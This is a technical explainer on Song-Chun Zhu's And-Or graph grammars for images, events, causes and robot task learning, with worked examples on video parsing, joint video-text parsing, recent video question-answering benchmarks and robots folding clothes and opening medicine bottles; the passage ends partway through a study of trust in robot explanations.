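# Song-Chun Zhu's And-Or graph as a representation of objects, events, causes and tasks

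## How the And-Or graph grew from images to events and causes

An And-Or graph (AOG) is a grammar drawn as a graph. A grammar of English specifies how a sentence breaks down into phrases and words, and which alternatives are allowed at each point. An And-Or graph does the same for a picture, an event or a cause, and assigns each alternative a probability. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher, and the mathematician David Mumford proposed it for images in 2006. Zhu's group later built And-Or graphs for events in time and for cause and effect, and in 2013 joined all three kinds into the spatial, temporal and causal And-Or graph (STC-AOG). The group has used these graphs to interpret video and to teach robots, and Zhu includes them in his theory of general intelligence.

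According to his Peking University faculty profile, Song-Chun Zhu came to the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2002 and moved in 2020 to Beijing, where he became director of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.

### The image grammar

*A Stochastic Grammar of Images* (Zhu and Mumford, 2006) returned to image parsing, a problem that computer vision researchers had mostly abandoned in the 1970s. Image parsing means explaining a whole picture as a hierarchy, from the scene down through objects and their parts to the pixels. Early attempts failed largely because no program could get reliably from raw pixels to symbols such as "wheel". Researchers turned instead to methods that learn the appearance of objects directly from examples. Zhu and Mumford objected that these methods needed too many examples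 and worked poorly on categories whose members differ in structure. A grammar could be more economical, because a small set of reusable parts can generate a far larger set of wholes. For example, cars and trucks both have wheels, and clocks and pictures both have frames.

Their example of a clock shows the types of node. *Clock* is an And-node, which means that all its children (hands, a frame and numbers) must be present. *Numbers* is an Or-node, where exactly one of several alternative children appears, each with its own probability. The numerals may be Arabic or Roman, or there may be none, and the grammar uses the "none" branch to allow for optional parts. *Hands* is another Or-node, with two hands or three. Those two choices alone give six kinds of clock, and every further Or-node multiplies the count. Terminal nodes, at the bottom of the graph, do not break down further. In a sentence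 the terminals are always words, but in an image a branch can stop at any level, because a car that fills the frame is an assembly of parts and the same car on the horizon is a small patch.

Choosing one alternative at each Or-node reached on the way down the graph produces a parse graph, which is one interpretation of a particular image. A parse graph contains a tree of parts and sideways links for the relations between them. In the clock, a hinge joins the hands, the rings of the frame share a centre, and the numerals sit along radii.

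Zhu and Mumford describe an experiment that shows how much the grammar depends on these relations. A program generated clocks from the grammar, at first using only the Or-node probabilities. These clocks had valid parts in absurd positions. The program then added relations one at a time, each time choosing the one on which its clocks differed most from real ones. The drawings looked like clocks after the program had matched relative position, then relative scale, the hinge and the containment of one part by another.

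Artificial intelligence researchers had used And/Or graphs to break problems into subproblems long before 2006. A solver must solve every subproblem at an And-node but only one at an Or-node. Martelli and Montanari (1973), in *Additive AND/OR Graphs*, gave two ways of searching such graphs and proved that both find an optimal solution whenever a solution exists. Zhu and Mumford acknowledge the earlier use in a footnote, citing Judea Pearl's work on heuristic search, and warn readers not to confuse the two. The uses are still related, because finding the most probable parse also means searching a graph for an optimal solution. In the stochastic version, the scores used in the search also define a probability for every interpretation, so a researcher can fit them to data, compare two readings of the same picture, or draw new examples from the model, as in the clock experiment.

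The fitting is simplest at the Or-nodes. If 70% of the clocks in a collection have Arabic numerals, that branch gets a weight of −log 0.7. But counting them requires images that somebody has already parsed. Zhu had founded an institute in China with a full-time annotation team to parse images, and Zhu and Mumford report that it had parsed more than 500,000 images or video frames covering 280 object categories. They wrote that there was no significant work yet on getting a computer to discover the nodes and the hierarchy by itself.

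### Events, causes and the joint graph

The definition of an And-node allows its children to be parts in space, steps in time, or conditions that together cause something. Zhu's group published a graph for events in 2011 and one for causes in 2013. Tu, Meng and colleagues (2013) presented spatial, temporal and causal graphs together in *Joint Video and Text Parsing for Understanding Events and Answering Queries*, a preprint that the magazine IEEE MultiMedia published the following year.

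The spatial graph (S-AOG) is the same as the image grammar. A table is an And-node made of a top above four legs, and an Or-node covers the different styles of table.

In the temporal graph (T-AOG), nodes represent events and the terminals are atomic actions, such as a person standing in a certain pose near a certain object. Buying food can consist of waiting and then ordering, represented by an And-node with its children in sequence. It can also consist of ordering straight away, so an Or-node above both versions represents them as alternatives.

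The causal graph (C-AOG) concerns fluents, a term from older AI research for properties of an object or person that can change over time, such as whether a door is open or how hungry someone is. Its Or-nodes list alternative causes of a change. A door may open because someone unlocks and pushes it, or because it is automatic and someone walks close. Each of these causes is an And-node because it needs both of its parts. The terminal nodes are events or fluents.

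Tu and colleagues use six kinds of link to join the three graphs, which would otherwise give unconnected accounts of a scene. The examples in the right-hand column are made up for illustration.

| Link | What it joins | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | an action and the one who does it | pushing → the visitor |
| Patient | an action and its target | pushing → the door |
| Location | an action and where it happens | pushing → the hallway |
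| HasFluent | an object and a property that can change | the door → open or closed |
| Causal | an event and the change it produces | pushing → the door becomes open |
| Trigger | a fluent and an event | hunger → buying food |

The links Agent, Patient and Location connect the temporal and spatial graphs, HasFluent connects the spatial and causal graphs, and Causal and Trigger connect the temporal and causal graphs. Tu and colleagues describe their work as the first to propose the joint graph, though they say that all three graphs already existed. The links were new, and they let evidence of one kind inform conclusions of another. For example, a program that has recognised a food truck has some reason to interpret the people standing beside it as customers.

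### Energy and probability

To turn the joint graph into a probability model, Tu and colleagues give every parse graph, written *pg*, a number called its energy. Low energy means a probable interpretation. Within each of the three graphs, the energy is the sum of one term for every choice made at an Or-node and one term for every relation between the children of an And-node. The joint energy adds the three totals and the energies of the linking relations:

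$$E_{STC}(pg) = E_S(pg) + E_T(pg) + E_C(pg) + \sum_{r \in R^*} E_R(r)$$

Here *R\** is the set of links in the parse graph that run between the spatial, temporal and causal parts. The probability then follows from

$$P(pg) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-E_{STC}(pg)}$$

where *Z* is the sum of the exponential term over all possible parse graphs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. An extra unit of energy makes an interpretation about 2.7 times less probable relative to its rivals. *Z* can be very hard to compute when there are many parse graphs, but it cancels out when one only wants to know which of two interpretations is better. *P(pg)* is also only a prior: it expresses what the grammar makes likely before anyone has looked at the video.

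An example with invented numbers shows how a link works. Suppose that people get food from a truck with probability 0.8 and from a vending machine with probability 0.2, and that a buyer waits with probability 0.7. The source of the food is a choice in the spatial graph, and whether the buyer waits is a choice in the temporal graph. Each choice has an energy equal to the negative natural logarithm of its probability. The link adds an energy of 1 to the combination "waits at the vending machine" because queues at vending machines are rare.

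| Interpretation | Energy, no link | Probability, no link | Energy, with link | Probability, with link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, waits | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Truck, does not wait | 1.43 | 0.24 | 1.43 | 0.26 |
| Machine, waits | 1.97 | 0.14 | 2.97 | 0.06 |
| Machine, does not wait | 2.81 | 0.06 | 2.81 | 0.07 |

The link makes the chance that the buyer waited depend on where the food came from. An observer who has identified a vending machine should put that chance at about 0.46, rather than the 0.70 that would apply if the two choices were independent.

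The link also raises the overall probability of the truck from 0.80 to about 0.88, although the figure at the Or-node is still 0.80. Once a graph has links, the figure at an Or-node no longer equals how often that branch occurs, and anyone who sets energies by hand or by simple counting has to allow for that. (Tu and colleagues permit both hand-set and learned energies.) For the same reason, Zhu and Mumford could not calculate the energies of their image relations directly from counts and had to adjust them repeatedly against samples from the model.

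### What the general definition covers, and what it leaves hard

By this point images, events and causes each had a separate And-Or graph, with definitions made for that kind of data. Kewei Tu, who had led the work on the joint graph, replaced these with a single definition that does not depend on the kind of data. In *Stochastic And-Or Grammars*, which appeared at a leading AI conference in 2016, Tu (2015) gives each node a parameter of any kind, such as a position for a piece of an image, a start and end time for an event, or a place in the sentence for a string of words. An And-rule specifies which combinations of the children's parameters are valid and how to compute the parent's parameter from them. An Or-rule has only a probability, and the probability of a complete parse is the product of the probabilities of the Or-rules used in it. One grammar can mix types of node, so the parse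 of a video of someone at a vending machine can contain both event nodes and object nodes.

Tu then shows that several older formalisms are special cases. They include the stochastic context-free grammars of linguistics, in which a phrase expands the same way regardless of what surrounds it, and some richer grammars that let parts of a phrase interleave. They also include the deformable part models once popular for detecting objects in images, and sum-product networks, a family of layered probability models. He gives explicit translations for the language grammars and the sum-product networks, and the size of each translation grows only in proportion to the size of the original.

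Finding the most probable parse is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast on every input. Tu gives an exact algorithm that is fast under two conditions. The grammar must be context-free, by which he means that relations hold only among the children of a single And-node and that those children do not overlap. The data must also satisfy his composition sparsity assumption, that the number of valid groupings of any given size grows only as a polynomial in the number of atoms. The algorithm starts from single atoms, combines groupings it has already found into larger ones, and keeps the most probable version of each, so its running time depends on how many groupings there are. A 20-word sentence, for example, has only 11 strings of ten consecutive words, whereas it would have 184,756 groupings of that size if any ten words could form one. Images satisfy the assumption if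 only rectangular patches count as groupings.

Tu notes that many practical And-Or graphs break the context-free condition by allowing relations between any two nodes, which makes inference much harder, and he leaves their analysis to future work. Links between graphs, like the one in the vending machine example, are generally of this kind. The guarantee therefore covers the basic structure of the STC-AOG but not these links, which were the reason for building it. Systems that use them have to rely on approximate search.

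The breadth of the definition shows what people can write down in the notation, not that anyone can learn such a grammar from data. If anything, breadth makes learning harder, since a richer class contains more grammars that fit the same examples. Tu's class contains all stochastic context-free grammars, so a method that could learn everything in it would have to learn those too. *Learning of Structurally Unambiguous Probabilistic Grammars* (2022) collects several of the theoretical results that suggest this is hard. E. Mark Gold showed that no learner that sees only valid sentences can be sure of eventually settling on the right context-free grammar, however many it sees. Abe and Warmuth showed that for probabilistic automata, a simpler kind of model, the computation needed for learning grows exponentially with the size of the alphabet unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory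 is false.

Those results describe the worst case, and a typical grammar may be much easier. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, generated artificial grammars with random rules and trained neural networks to name the top symbol of each sentence. They argue that the task cannot be done efficiently without recovering the hidden tree. The networks learned the task from a number of examples that grew only as a power of the vocabulary size and the number of rules. This result is encouraging for learning hierarchical structure, but less clearly so for learning And-Or graphs, because the networks store what they learned in their weights rather than in a graph that a person can read. The usual way to fit an explicit grammar alternates between guessing the parses and re-estimating the rule probabilities, and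 Parley and colleagues note that it is still not guaranteed to reach the best solution.

Zhu's group did try to learn explicit And-Or graphs, including their structure. In *Unsupervised Structure Learning of Stochastic And-Or Grammars*, Tu, Pavlovskaia and Zhu began with a grammar that listed every training example. Their program then added small fragments, each an And-node over several Or-nodes, whenever a fragment made the grammar more probable given the data, with a penalty for size. They trained it on 55 videos of indoor activities and tested it on six. On a score from 0 to 1 for how well the events it found matched human annotations, the best of three variants reached 0.83, against 0.81 for the best earlier method, a difference that means little with six test videos. On a harder version of the data, in which they had split the most common actions into random subtypes, the scores were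 0.81 and 0.58. Both tests were made easier because people had already marked every atomic action with its start and end time.

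## Understanding events in video

In the tests just described, people had already marked the actions. A program given raw video has to find them itself, and Zhu's group published two papers on that problem in 2011. *Parsing Video Events with Goal Inference and Intent Prediction* (Pei, Jia and Zhu) used an event grammar to interpret videos of 12 kinds of everyday event. *Unsupervised Learning of Event AND-OR Grammar and Semantics from Video* (Si, Pei and colleagues) showed how a program could learn such a grammar. The group then combined them in a longer paper, *Learning and Parsing Video Events with Goal and Intent Prediction*, which gives the fullest account of the system.

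### From poses to events

At the lowest level, the program checks each frame for simple facts about people and objects. For the office scene, Pei, Si and colleagues chose 24 of them, such as whether a person is near the water dispenser, bending down or touching a mug. The detectors were crude. A person counted as touching the phone if enough skin-coloured pixels appeared in the phone's part of the image, and a laptop counted as showing a soccer match if there was a lot of green on the screen.

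An atomic action is a set of these facts that are true at the same time. "Use dispenser", for example, consists of being near the dispenser, bending, and touching the mug. Its probability is proportional to the product of the probabilities of the three facts, so one doubtful detection lowers the probability of the action.

The program learned on its own which combinations to treat as actions. It cut the video into clips of five frames, listed the facts that held in each clip, and grouped similar lists, which gave 26 atomic actions. To find longer events, it first collapsed repetitions, so that a long stretch of typing became a single symbol. It then looked for pairs of actions that often occurred in succession. If replacing a pair with a new symbol shortened the description of the whole video, the program made the pair an And-node and searched again with the new symbol in place. Finally,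 it aligned sequences that involved the same object and turned the differences between them into Or-nodes. For example, it merged four sequences with a mug into one event, fetching water, in which emptying the mug and adding tea are optional.

The program received no information about which events occurred or when, but people had chosen the 24 facts and the objects of interest, and finding those objects in each scene was only partly automatic.

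### Guessing the goal of an unfinished event

To interpret new video, the system uses a version of the Earley parser, an algorithm that Jay Earley devised in 1968 for context-free grammars. It reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a list of every rule that could still apply, with a marker in each rule to separate what has happened from what should come next. It repeats three steps:

1. **Prediction.** If the marker stands before a composite event, the parser adds the rules for that event to the list, with their markers at the start.
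2. **Scanning.** If the marker stands before an atomic action and that action occurs, the parser moves the marker past it.
3. **Completion.** If the marker reaches the end of a rule, the parser goes back to the rules that were waiting for that event and moves their markers forward.

A simplified version of the office grammar shows how this produces a guess about someone's goal. Suppose that there are only two events, making a phone call and fetching water, and that fetching water has four versions with these invented probabilities:

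| Steps | Probability |
|---|---|
| take mug, get water | 0.4 |
| take mug, add tea, get water | 0.3 |
| take mug, empty it, get water | 0.2 |
| take mug, empty it, add tea, get water | 0.1 |

A person picks up the mug. Scanning moves the marker in all four versions, while the phone call stays at its start, so the best guess at the goal is fetching water. The next step is getting water with probability 0.4, adding tea with 0.3 and emptying the mug with 0.3. If the person now walks to the tea box, only the second version still fits. "Add tea" consists of arriving at the tea box and using it. Once both have happened, completion moves the marker in the longer rule, and the only step left is getting water. If the phone rings first, the call starts as a separate event and the water-fetching rule stays on the list, unfinished.

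Real detectors often report several possible actions for the same frame. Whenever an action may have occurred, the parser therefore keeps two interpretations, one in which it occurred and one in which it has not yet occurred. The number of interpretations grows quickly. In an example from Pei and colleagues with two small events and five atomic actions, the worst case yields two interpretations (partial parse graphs) at the first moment and seven at the second. Their program drops any interpretation whose probability falls below a threshold. They found that the number remaining fell sharply at certain "decision moments", when a critical action ruled out most of the alternatives.

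The training video lasted 60 minutes and the test video 50, and they covered five scenes: an office, a lab, a hallway, a corridor and an outdoor area with vending machines. The system recognised 83 of the 87 events in the test, or 95%, and three of its four errors were in the office. When Pei and colleagues stopped the video at 30 points in the middle of events, the system correctly named the person's goal at 90% of them and the next action at 87%. Five people made the same kinds of judgements about a video in which a phone call interrupts someone fetching water. Their average probabilities differed from the system's but led to the same choices.

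These are good results for such crude detectors, partly because of the grammar. On a set of 12,061 frames, atomic actions were much easier to recognise with the event context than without it. But 30 stopping points is a small sample, and the test does not show how well a grammar learned in one office would work in another.

### Learning causes by watching

The event grammar represents what follows what, but not what makes a door open or a light go on. Fire and Zhu (2013), in *Using Causal Induction in Humans to Learn and Infer Causality from Video*, tried to learn this too. They borrowed two rules of thumb from research on how people learn causes: a cause comes shortly before its effect, and the causes are things that agents do. Their program considers every pair of an action and a fluent change that fits these rules. It sorts the moments of the video into four groups, according to whether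 the action occurred and whether the change occurred, and compares the observed shares *f* with the shares *h* that its current model predicts:

$$IG = \sum_{i=0}^{3} f_i \log \frac{f_i}{h_i}$$

This quantity is the information gain. The program adds the pair with the largest gain to the causal graph, updates the model and repeats.

A simpler measure is ΔP, the difference between the probability of the change with the action and without it. Fire and Zhu found that ΔP failed on video of an elevator, where the door opens because someone presses the call button. The numbers below are invented to show why. Suppose the door opens at 20 of 1,000 moments, the detector sometimes misses the button press, and a few people happen to walk away just as the door opens.

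| Action | Times detected | Times the door opened | ΔP | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the button | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.077 |
| Walking away | 3 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.012 |

ΔP is higher for walking away than for the button because walking away coincided with a door opening every time, even though it happened only three times. The information gain, measured here against a model in which actions and door openings are independent, is about six times larger for the button because the button accounts for far more of the openings.

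For the first experiment, Fire and Zhu recorded about 120 minutes of video of doorways, an elevator and an office, with 21 kinds of action. Given perfect detections, the program added the true causes for the door and the light before any false ones, and information gain dropped clearly from the true causes to the false ones. The drop was less clear for a computer monitor, because the video did not show whether the monitor had power or the computer was awake. Detection errors reduced the information gains.

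The second experiment compared the causal graph's estimates with people's. Fifteen volunteers watched about 20 minutes of video that paused at set frames. At each pause they divided 100 points among the possible states of things that were hard or impossible to see, such as whether a light was on or a person was thirsty. In the hallway video, the program's estimates were close to the human ones. At one point the light detector reported changes although nobody had touched the switch, and the causal graph's most probable explanation was that the detector was wrong. People also judged that the light stayed in one state throughout, though they disagreed about which. The program did worse on the office video, where it had no detections of fluents and poor detections of actions, but it still did better than a baseline that gave every state equal probability.

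That is a very weak baseline, and Fire and Zhu report the comparison as distances on a plot rather than as an accuracy. The title also refers specifically to causal induction in humans. The program learns what a person watching would take to be a cause, and it cannot press the button itself to check. In a later paper, *Inferring Hidden Statuses and Actions in Video by Causal Reasoning*, they extended the causal graph over time so it could also fill in actions the detectors had missed.

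### Adding a written description

Tu and colleagues built a system on their joint graph and gave it a second source of information, a short text about the video. The system first makes one parse graph from the video and another from the text. It then looks for a joint parse graph that explains both, by maximising

$$P(pg_{joint})\, P(pg_{video}, pg_{text} \mid pg_{joint})\, P(video \mid pg_{video})\, P(text \mid pg_{text})$$

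The first factor is the prior from the joint And-Or graph. The second is how likely the joint parse is to have produced the separate parses of the video and the text. It allows for the different things that cameras and writers leave out. Reaching for a cup normally appears only in the video, and a person's name only in the text, so neither omission should lower this factor much. The last two factors measure how well each separate parse fits its input.

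The search starts from the two parse graphs side by side and changes them with three operations:

- **Matching** merges two nodes that refer to the same thing. If the video parser has found a vehicle and the text mentions a food truck, the merged node becomes a food truck, the more specific of the two.
- **Revision** removes or changes as little as possible to resolve a contradiction, such as someone buying a book from a food truck.
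- **Deduction** adds facts that neither source contains but the And-Or graph makes likely. A person who has bought food now has food. If several additions are about equally likely, the system adds none of them.

In one example, the video showed people waiting and taking turns, but the video parser could not identify what they were waiting for, and the text mentioned only a food truck. The two parse graphs had no object in common. Deduction connected them through buying food, an event that involves both the waiting and the food truck.

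Tu and colleagues tested the system on two sets of 15 surveillance clips, one from a hallway and one from a courtyard. Five people described each clip at three levels of detail. The first was one or two sentences ("The person drinks water"), the second gave more of the visible details, and the third added what a viewer could only infer ("The person is thirsty"). The researchers scored a result based on one person's text by comparing it with a reference graph, which they had merged from the other four people's descriptions and checked by hand.

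Precision, the share of a parse graph that was correct, was close to 1 for the video alone, the text alone and the two combined. Joint parsing of video and text raised recall, the share of the reference graph that the system found, at every level of detail in the text. With even the shortest descriptions, joint parsing had recall close to that of all three levels of text without the video, and further text helped less and less.

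Another test used plain English questions about what happened, where, when and why. Answers from the joint parse graphs were better than those from the video or the text alone, and the largest improvement was on "why" questions. The video parser rarely detects a reason and the text often omits it, but deduction can supply one. For example, the system answers that a man buys food because he is hungry. If neither the video nor the text gives a sign of hunger, that answer comes from a link between hunger and buying food that the researchers put in the graph, so it is a sensible default rather than a finding about this particular man.

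The researchers also varied how freely the system could deduce facts. On courtyard clips with complex events, a moderate amount of deduction raised recall without lowering precision. More deduction raised recall modestly but reduced precision dramatically, and any deduction beyond that added only false facts.

The greatest limitation was that Tu and colleagues had to build the And-Or graph by hand for each of the two datasets, along with an ontology, a list of the types of object, event and fluent that the system could represent. They also gave the ontology to the five describers to restrict what they wrote about. A third scene would have needed a new graph, and the researchers list learning the graph from data as future work.

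### Grammar on top of neural networks

By 2017 neural networks had replaced skin-colour detectors, and the group used them to supply the lowest level of the graph. *Predicting Human Activities Using Stochastic Grammar* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2017) combines a temporal graph with a spatial one and leaves out causes. In the spatial graph, each step of an activity consists of a human action, the objects nearby and the way each object is being used (its affordance). Neural networks estimate the probabilities of these labels. The program divides the video into segments, corrects the labels to fit the grammar, and uses the Earley parser to list the possible next steps. It learned the grammar's rules from sequences of steps.

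The test dataset, CAD-120, has 120 videos with depth information in which four people perform ten activities, such as microwaving food. Qi and colleagues trained on three people and tested on the fourth, repeating this for each person. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for the current frame and for the next three seconds. ATCRF, the strongest earlier method, is a probabilistic model of people and objects over time. The LSTM is a neural network for sequences, trained on the same features.

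| Method | Action, now | Affordance, now | Action, next 3 s | Affordance, next 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 36.4 | 42.3 | 24.1 | 31.2 |
| ATCRF | 70.3 | 85.4 | 49.6 | 67.2 |
| Qi and colleagues | 76.5 | 82.4 | 55.2 | 73.5 |

The grammar helped most with prediction, where it beat ATCRF by about six points on both measures even though it was slightly worse at recognising current affordances. It could also correct errors in its input, raising the accuracy of the action labels from 50.9% to 86.7% in one video of a person stacking objects. The wide margin over the LSTM is weaker evidence for the grammar, because 120 videos are very little data for a neural network that has to learn the structure of activities from scratch.

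The weak point was the connection between the networks and the parser. A classic Earley parser needs a grammatical sequence of symbols, and one wrong label from a network can make the sequence ungrammatical. Qi and colleagues handled this by generating many valid sequences and making predictions from the one closest to the input. The group later built a generalized Earley parser that works directly on the networks' probabilities. In *Activity Grammars for Temporal Action Segmentation*, Gong, Lee and colleagues (2023) extended that parser and added recursive rules, which can describe a step that repeats any number of times. Their grammar improved the output of existing neural networks on two standard sets of cooking videos, so grammars were still useful for correcting a network's output six years later.

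### Video question answering in 2026

All of these systems are now obsolete. People now ask questions about a video using a multimodal model, a large neural network that takes in video and text and produces text, with no grammar or ontology for the scene.

Models have improved very quickly at answering questions about video. The original *Perception Test* (2023) posed multiple-choice questions about short videos of people handling objects. The best model without special training scored 46.2%, while 30 people scored 91.4% on a sample of 126 questions. *Perception Test 2026* (Kitashov, Carreira and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2026 competition also scored 91.4%. The human and winning scores are not strictly comparable, because the competition used more than 13,000 questions, including harder types added later. The winner combined three models that scored between 78%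 and 83% individually, but the runner-up reached 91.0% with a single model and careful prompting. Most of the hardest remaining questions were about intuitive physics, such as judging the temperature of poured water.

Longer videos still require more than one model. Kitashov and colleagues report that, on questions about walks of roughly a kilometre through a city, a system that could use 3D reconstruction and mapping tools with no limit on computation scored 90.5%, while a single general model scored 60.4%. The team that won the prize for this task used a model to write a timestamped log of street names, turns and landmarks, then answered the questions from the log. A person can read and check such a log, as they can a parse graph, but no grammar limits what the log can contain.

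Models score lower on tests designed to catch lucky guesses. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) asks groups of four related questions and gives little credit for isolated correct answers. When it appeared in April, Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.4 and human experts 90.7. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) reported in September that more than half of the models it tested scored below the 25% expected from guessing when asked to retrieve frames by their place in time, though people scored only 44%.

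The closest modern counterpart to the "why" questions of Tu and colleagues is *CaST-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can trace the chain of causes behind an event in a video. Models answered more accurately when they reasoned through a causal chain than when they answered directly, and they gained a further 20 to 25 points when given the ideal chain instead of their own. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer ones have since replaced, so the gap may be smaller now. In the 2013 system, the researchers supplied the causal links themselves for two scenes, whereas these models have to work them out for any video.

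## Robots that learn and plan tasks

An And-Or graph that describes how people do a task can also serve as a plan for doing it. To interpret a video, a parser compares the graph with actions that have already happened. To plan, a robot follows the same rules forward and picks its next action from those the graph allows. Zhu's group built several robot systems on this idea, starting in 2015 with one that folds clothes.

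### Folding clothes

Shukla, Xiong and Zhu (2015), in *A Unified Framework for Human-Robot Knowledge Transfer*, taught a two-armed industrial robot to fold clothes from a live demonstration. The robot had a camera that records depth as well as colour, and it needed no labelled data. It built an STC-AOG with three parts:

- The spatial graph stores the garments. It represents each one by its outline and a set of key points, and the folding algorithm takes both as input, so it can handle garments of different shapes.
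- The temporal graph stores the folding actions and the steps in each.
- The causal graph stores what the actions change and the preconditions for each change.

Fire and Zhu's method for learning causes from video compares many moments with and without an action. Shukla and colleagues wanted a robot to infer a cause from a single demonstration, so they used the dynamics model, a psychological theory in which causes are combinations of forces. Their program describes the state of the cloth as a vector (a list of numbers) and treats an action as a force that pushes the cloth in some direction. It adds this force to any others acting. If the total points in nearly the same direction as the vector for the observed end state, the program labels the action as the cause of the change.

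For example, suppose two numbers describe a towel's state. The hand exerts a force of (4, 1) and the other forces add up to (−1, 0), so the total force is (3, 1). An end state of (6, 2) points in the same direction as the total force, so the program records the hand movement as the cause. It would not do so if the end state were (−1, 3), which is at right angles to the total force.

The method assumes that anything that pushes the right way at the right time is a cause, instead of relying on repeated demonstrations, so it cannot rule out coincidence from a single demonstration. This assumption is reasonable for cloth on a table, where hands cause nearly all the movement, but less so for a light that someone switches on from across the room.

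Once the robot has the causal graph, it can plan. Shukla and colleagues liken their procedure to a planning graph, an older technique that links states to the actions that lead from one to the next. To fold a shirt, a planner can start from the folded state, find an action that produces it, and check what that action requires, such as sleeves that are already tucked in. It repeats this until it reaches the shirt's current state. The temporal graph then breaks each action into steps, and the spatial graph supplies the points on the cloth.

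Xiong, Shukla and colleagues (2016) developed the system further in *Robot learning with a spatial, temporal, and causal and-or graph*, using feedback control to correct the robot's movements as it worked. They report that the robot folded cloth accurately after a few demonstrations and could apply the skill to other clothing. A later UCLA dissertation, *Utility Learning, Non-Markovian Planning, and Task-Oriented Programming Language*, added utility, a measure of how desirable an outcome is. It used the same framework for a chatbot that learned from a few transcripts how to conduct a dialogue.

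Shukla and colleagues also proposed a way to measure how well a skill survives being passed on, which they called the Knowledge Transfer Test. A human judge first scores a person performing the task. Three transfers follow, and the judge scores the learner after each:

1. The person teaches the task to a robot.
2. The robot passes it to a second robot.
3. The second robot teaches it to a person who does not know the task.

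The first robot passes if all three scores are within 10% of the original one.

The cloth-folding robot passed the first part. For the second, the researchers saved its graph and loaded it into a different type of robot, which also passed. They report that the robot taught a person too, but most people can already fold clothes, so they left robot-to-human teaching for future work. They give no scores, so readers can't check the 10% margin.

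Copying the graph in the second transfer is easy. It is more interesting that a robot with a different body could use it. The third transfer would properly test whether people can learn from such a graph only if the learner could not already do the task.

### Opening medicine bottles

A camera captures most of what matters in folding a shirt, but not how hard someone presses on a child-safety cap, and a robot that copies only the visible twist will fail to open the bottle. For *A tale of two explanations* (2019), Edmonds, Gao and colleagues therefore recorded people opening bottles while wearing a glove that measures the hand's position and the forces on it. They collected 64 demonstrations: 29 with a bottle that has no lock, 23 with one that needs a push and a twist, and 12 with one that needs a pinch and a twist.

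People labelled the actions in each recording, such as approach, grasp, push, twist and pull. A program then built a temporal graph from the labelled sequences, using the fragment-by-fragment method of Tu, Pavlovskaia and Zhu. It looked for the grammar *G* that was most probable given the demonstrations *X*:

$$p(G \mid X) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-\alpha \lVert G \rVert} \prod_{x_i \in X} p(x_i \mid G)$$

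Here α sets the strength of the penalty on the grammar's size, ‖*G*‖.

Edmonds and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next action from touch. The main difficulty was that the robot's gripper is very different from a human hand. The glove supplies 80 numbers at each moment, but the robot supplies only four, one for the gripper's position and three for forces. To solve this, they built the network in three parts. The first compresses the glove's 80 numbers to eight. The second converts the robot's four numbers into the same eight, in effect estimating what a human hand would have felt. It learned this from examples in which a person and the robot had each completed the same action. The third takes the eight numbers and the current action and gives a probability for each possible next action.

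The grammar tracks the whole sequence of actions but has no information about the bottle in the gripper. The network responds to the bottle, but it uses only the current action and can choose the next one out of order. The generalized Earley parser combines the grammar and the network, because it accepts a probability for every action at each step instead of one definite symbol.

Edmonds and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy grammar in which the robot grasps, then either pushes (probability 0.6) or pinches (0.4), then twists, then pulls. In their example, the robot has just grasped the cap, and the touch network gives pinching a probability of 0.6 and every other action 0.1. The parser multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales the results so that they add to 1.

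| Next action | Grammar | Touch network | Product | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Pinch | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| Grasp, twist or pull | 0 | 0.1 each | 0 | 0 |

The robot pinches, although the grammar alone favours pushing. The grammar's zeros are just as important, because they prevented the robot from pulling before it had twisted, however strongly the network favoured pulling. *Feeling the Force*, by Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, describes a 2017 version of the system and writes this rule in an equivalent form, as a sum of two energies.

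When the parser interprets a recording, it also has to work out where one action ends and the next begins. Edmonds (2021), in *Learning How and Why*, gives the numbers for a recording of six frames with the same toy grammar. After two frames, "grasp" has a probability of 0.36 and "grasp, pinch" has 0.024. The third frame looks like a pinch, with probability 0.6. The pinch may have continued from the second frame or may have only just started, so the parser adds the two possibilities:

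$$0.6 \times (0.024 + 0.4 \times 0.36) = 0.101$$

The same calculation for "grasp, push" gives 0.1 × (0.036 + 0.6 × 0.36) = 0.025, so pinching is again four times as probable. A planning robot has an easier job because it knows which actions it has already performed, and the parser discards every sequence that conflicts with them.

Edmonds and colleagues tested the grammar alone, the network alone and the combination on a two-armed Baxter robot. Each method had 31 attempts at each of five bottles, three familiar and two new. The combination had the highest success rate on every bottle, although the rates are plotted without exact figures. Across all five bottles, it was significantly better than the grammar alone (p = 0.0015) and the network alone (p < 0.001). The grammar and the network did not differ significantly (p = 0.72).

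The grammar did slightly better than the network on the familiar bottle with no lock, and the network did better on the one that needs a pinch. On new bottles, the grammar did about as well as on familiar ones of the same type, while the network's performance dropped significantly. This is good evidence for keeping the order of steps in a separate graph, since the order stays the same when a cap feels different.

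However, the test was not very demanding. Neither new bottle had a pinch-and-twist lock, the hardest type. The grammar-only method was also a weak baseline, because it chose at random according to the grammar's probabilities and had no information about which lock the bottle had.

Edmonds and colleagues also designed each of the robot's basic actions by hand and assumed that every human action had a robot equivalent. The grammar can produce sequences that nobody demonstrated, but they acknowledge that it cannot discover an entirely new action. *Mirroring without Overimitation* (2018) loosens the assumption of equivalent actions. It defines the goal as a state of the object, such as an open bottle, and lets the robot work out how to reach it, so the robot can use a different movement from the person's.

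### Whether explanations increased trust

The bottle system's grammar can show the sequence of actions as the robot chooses them, and its touch model can show the forces on the gripper as colours from green to red. Edmonds and colleagues tested whether either display made people trust the robot more. They recruited 163 students and excluded 13 who failed a check on whether they understood the touch display. That left 150, with 30 in each of five groups.

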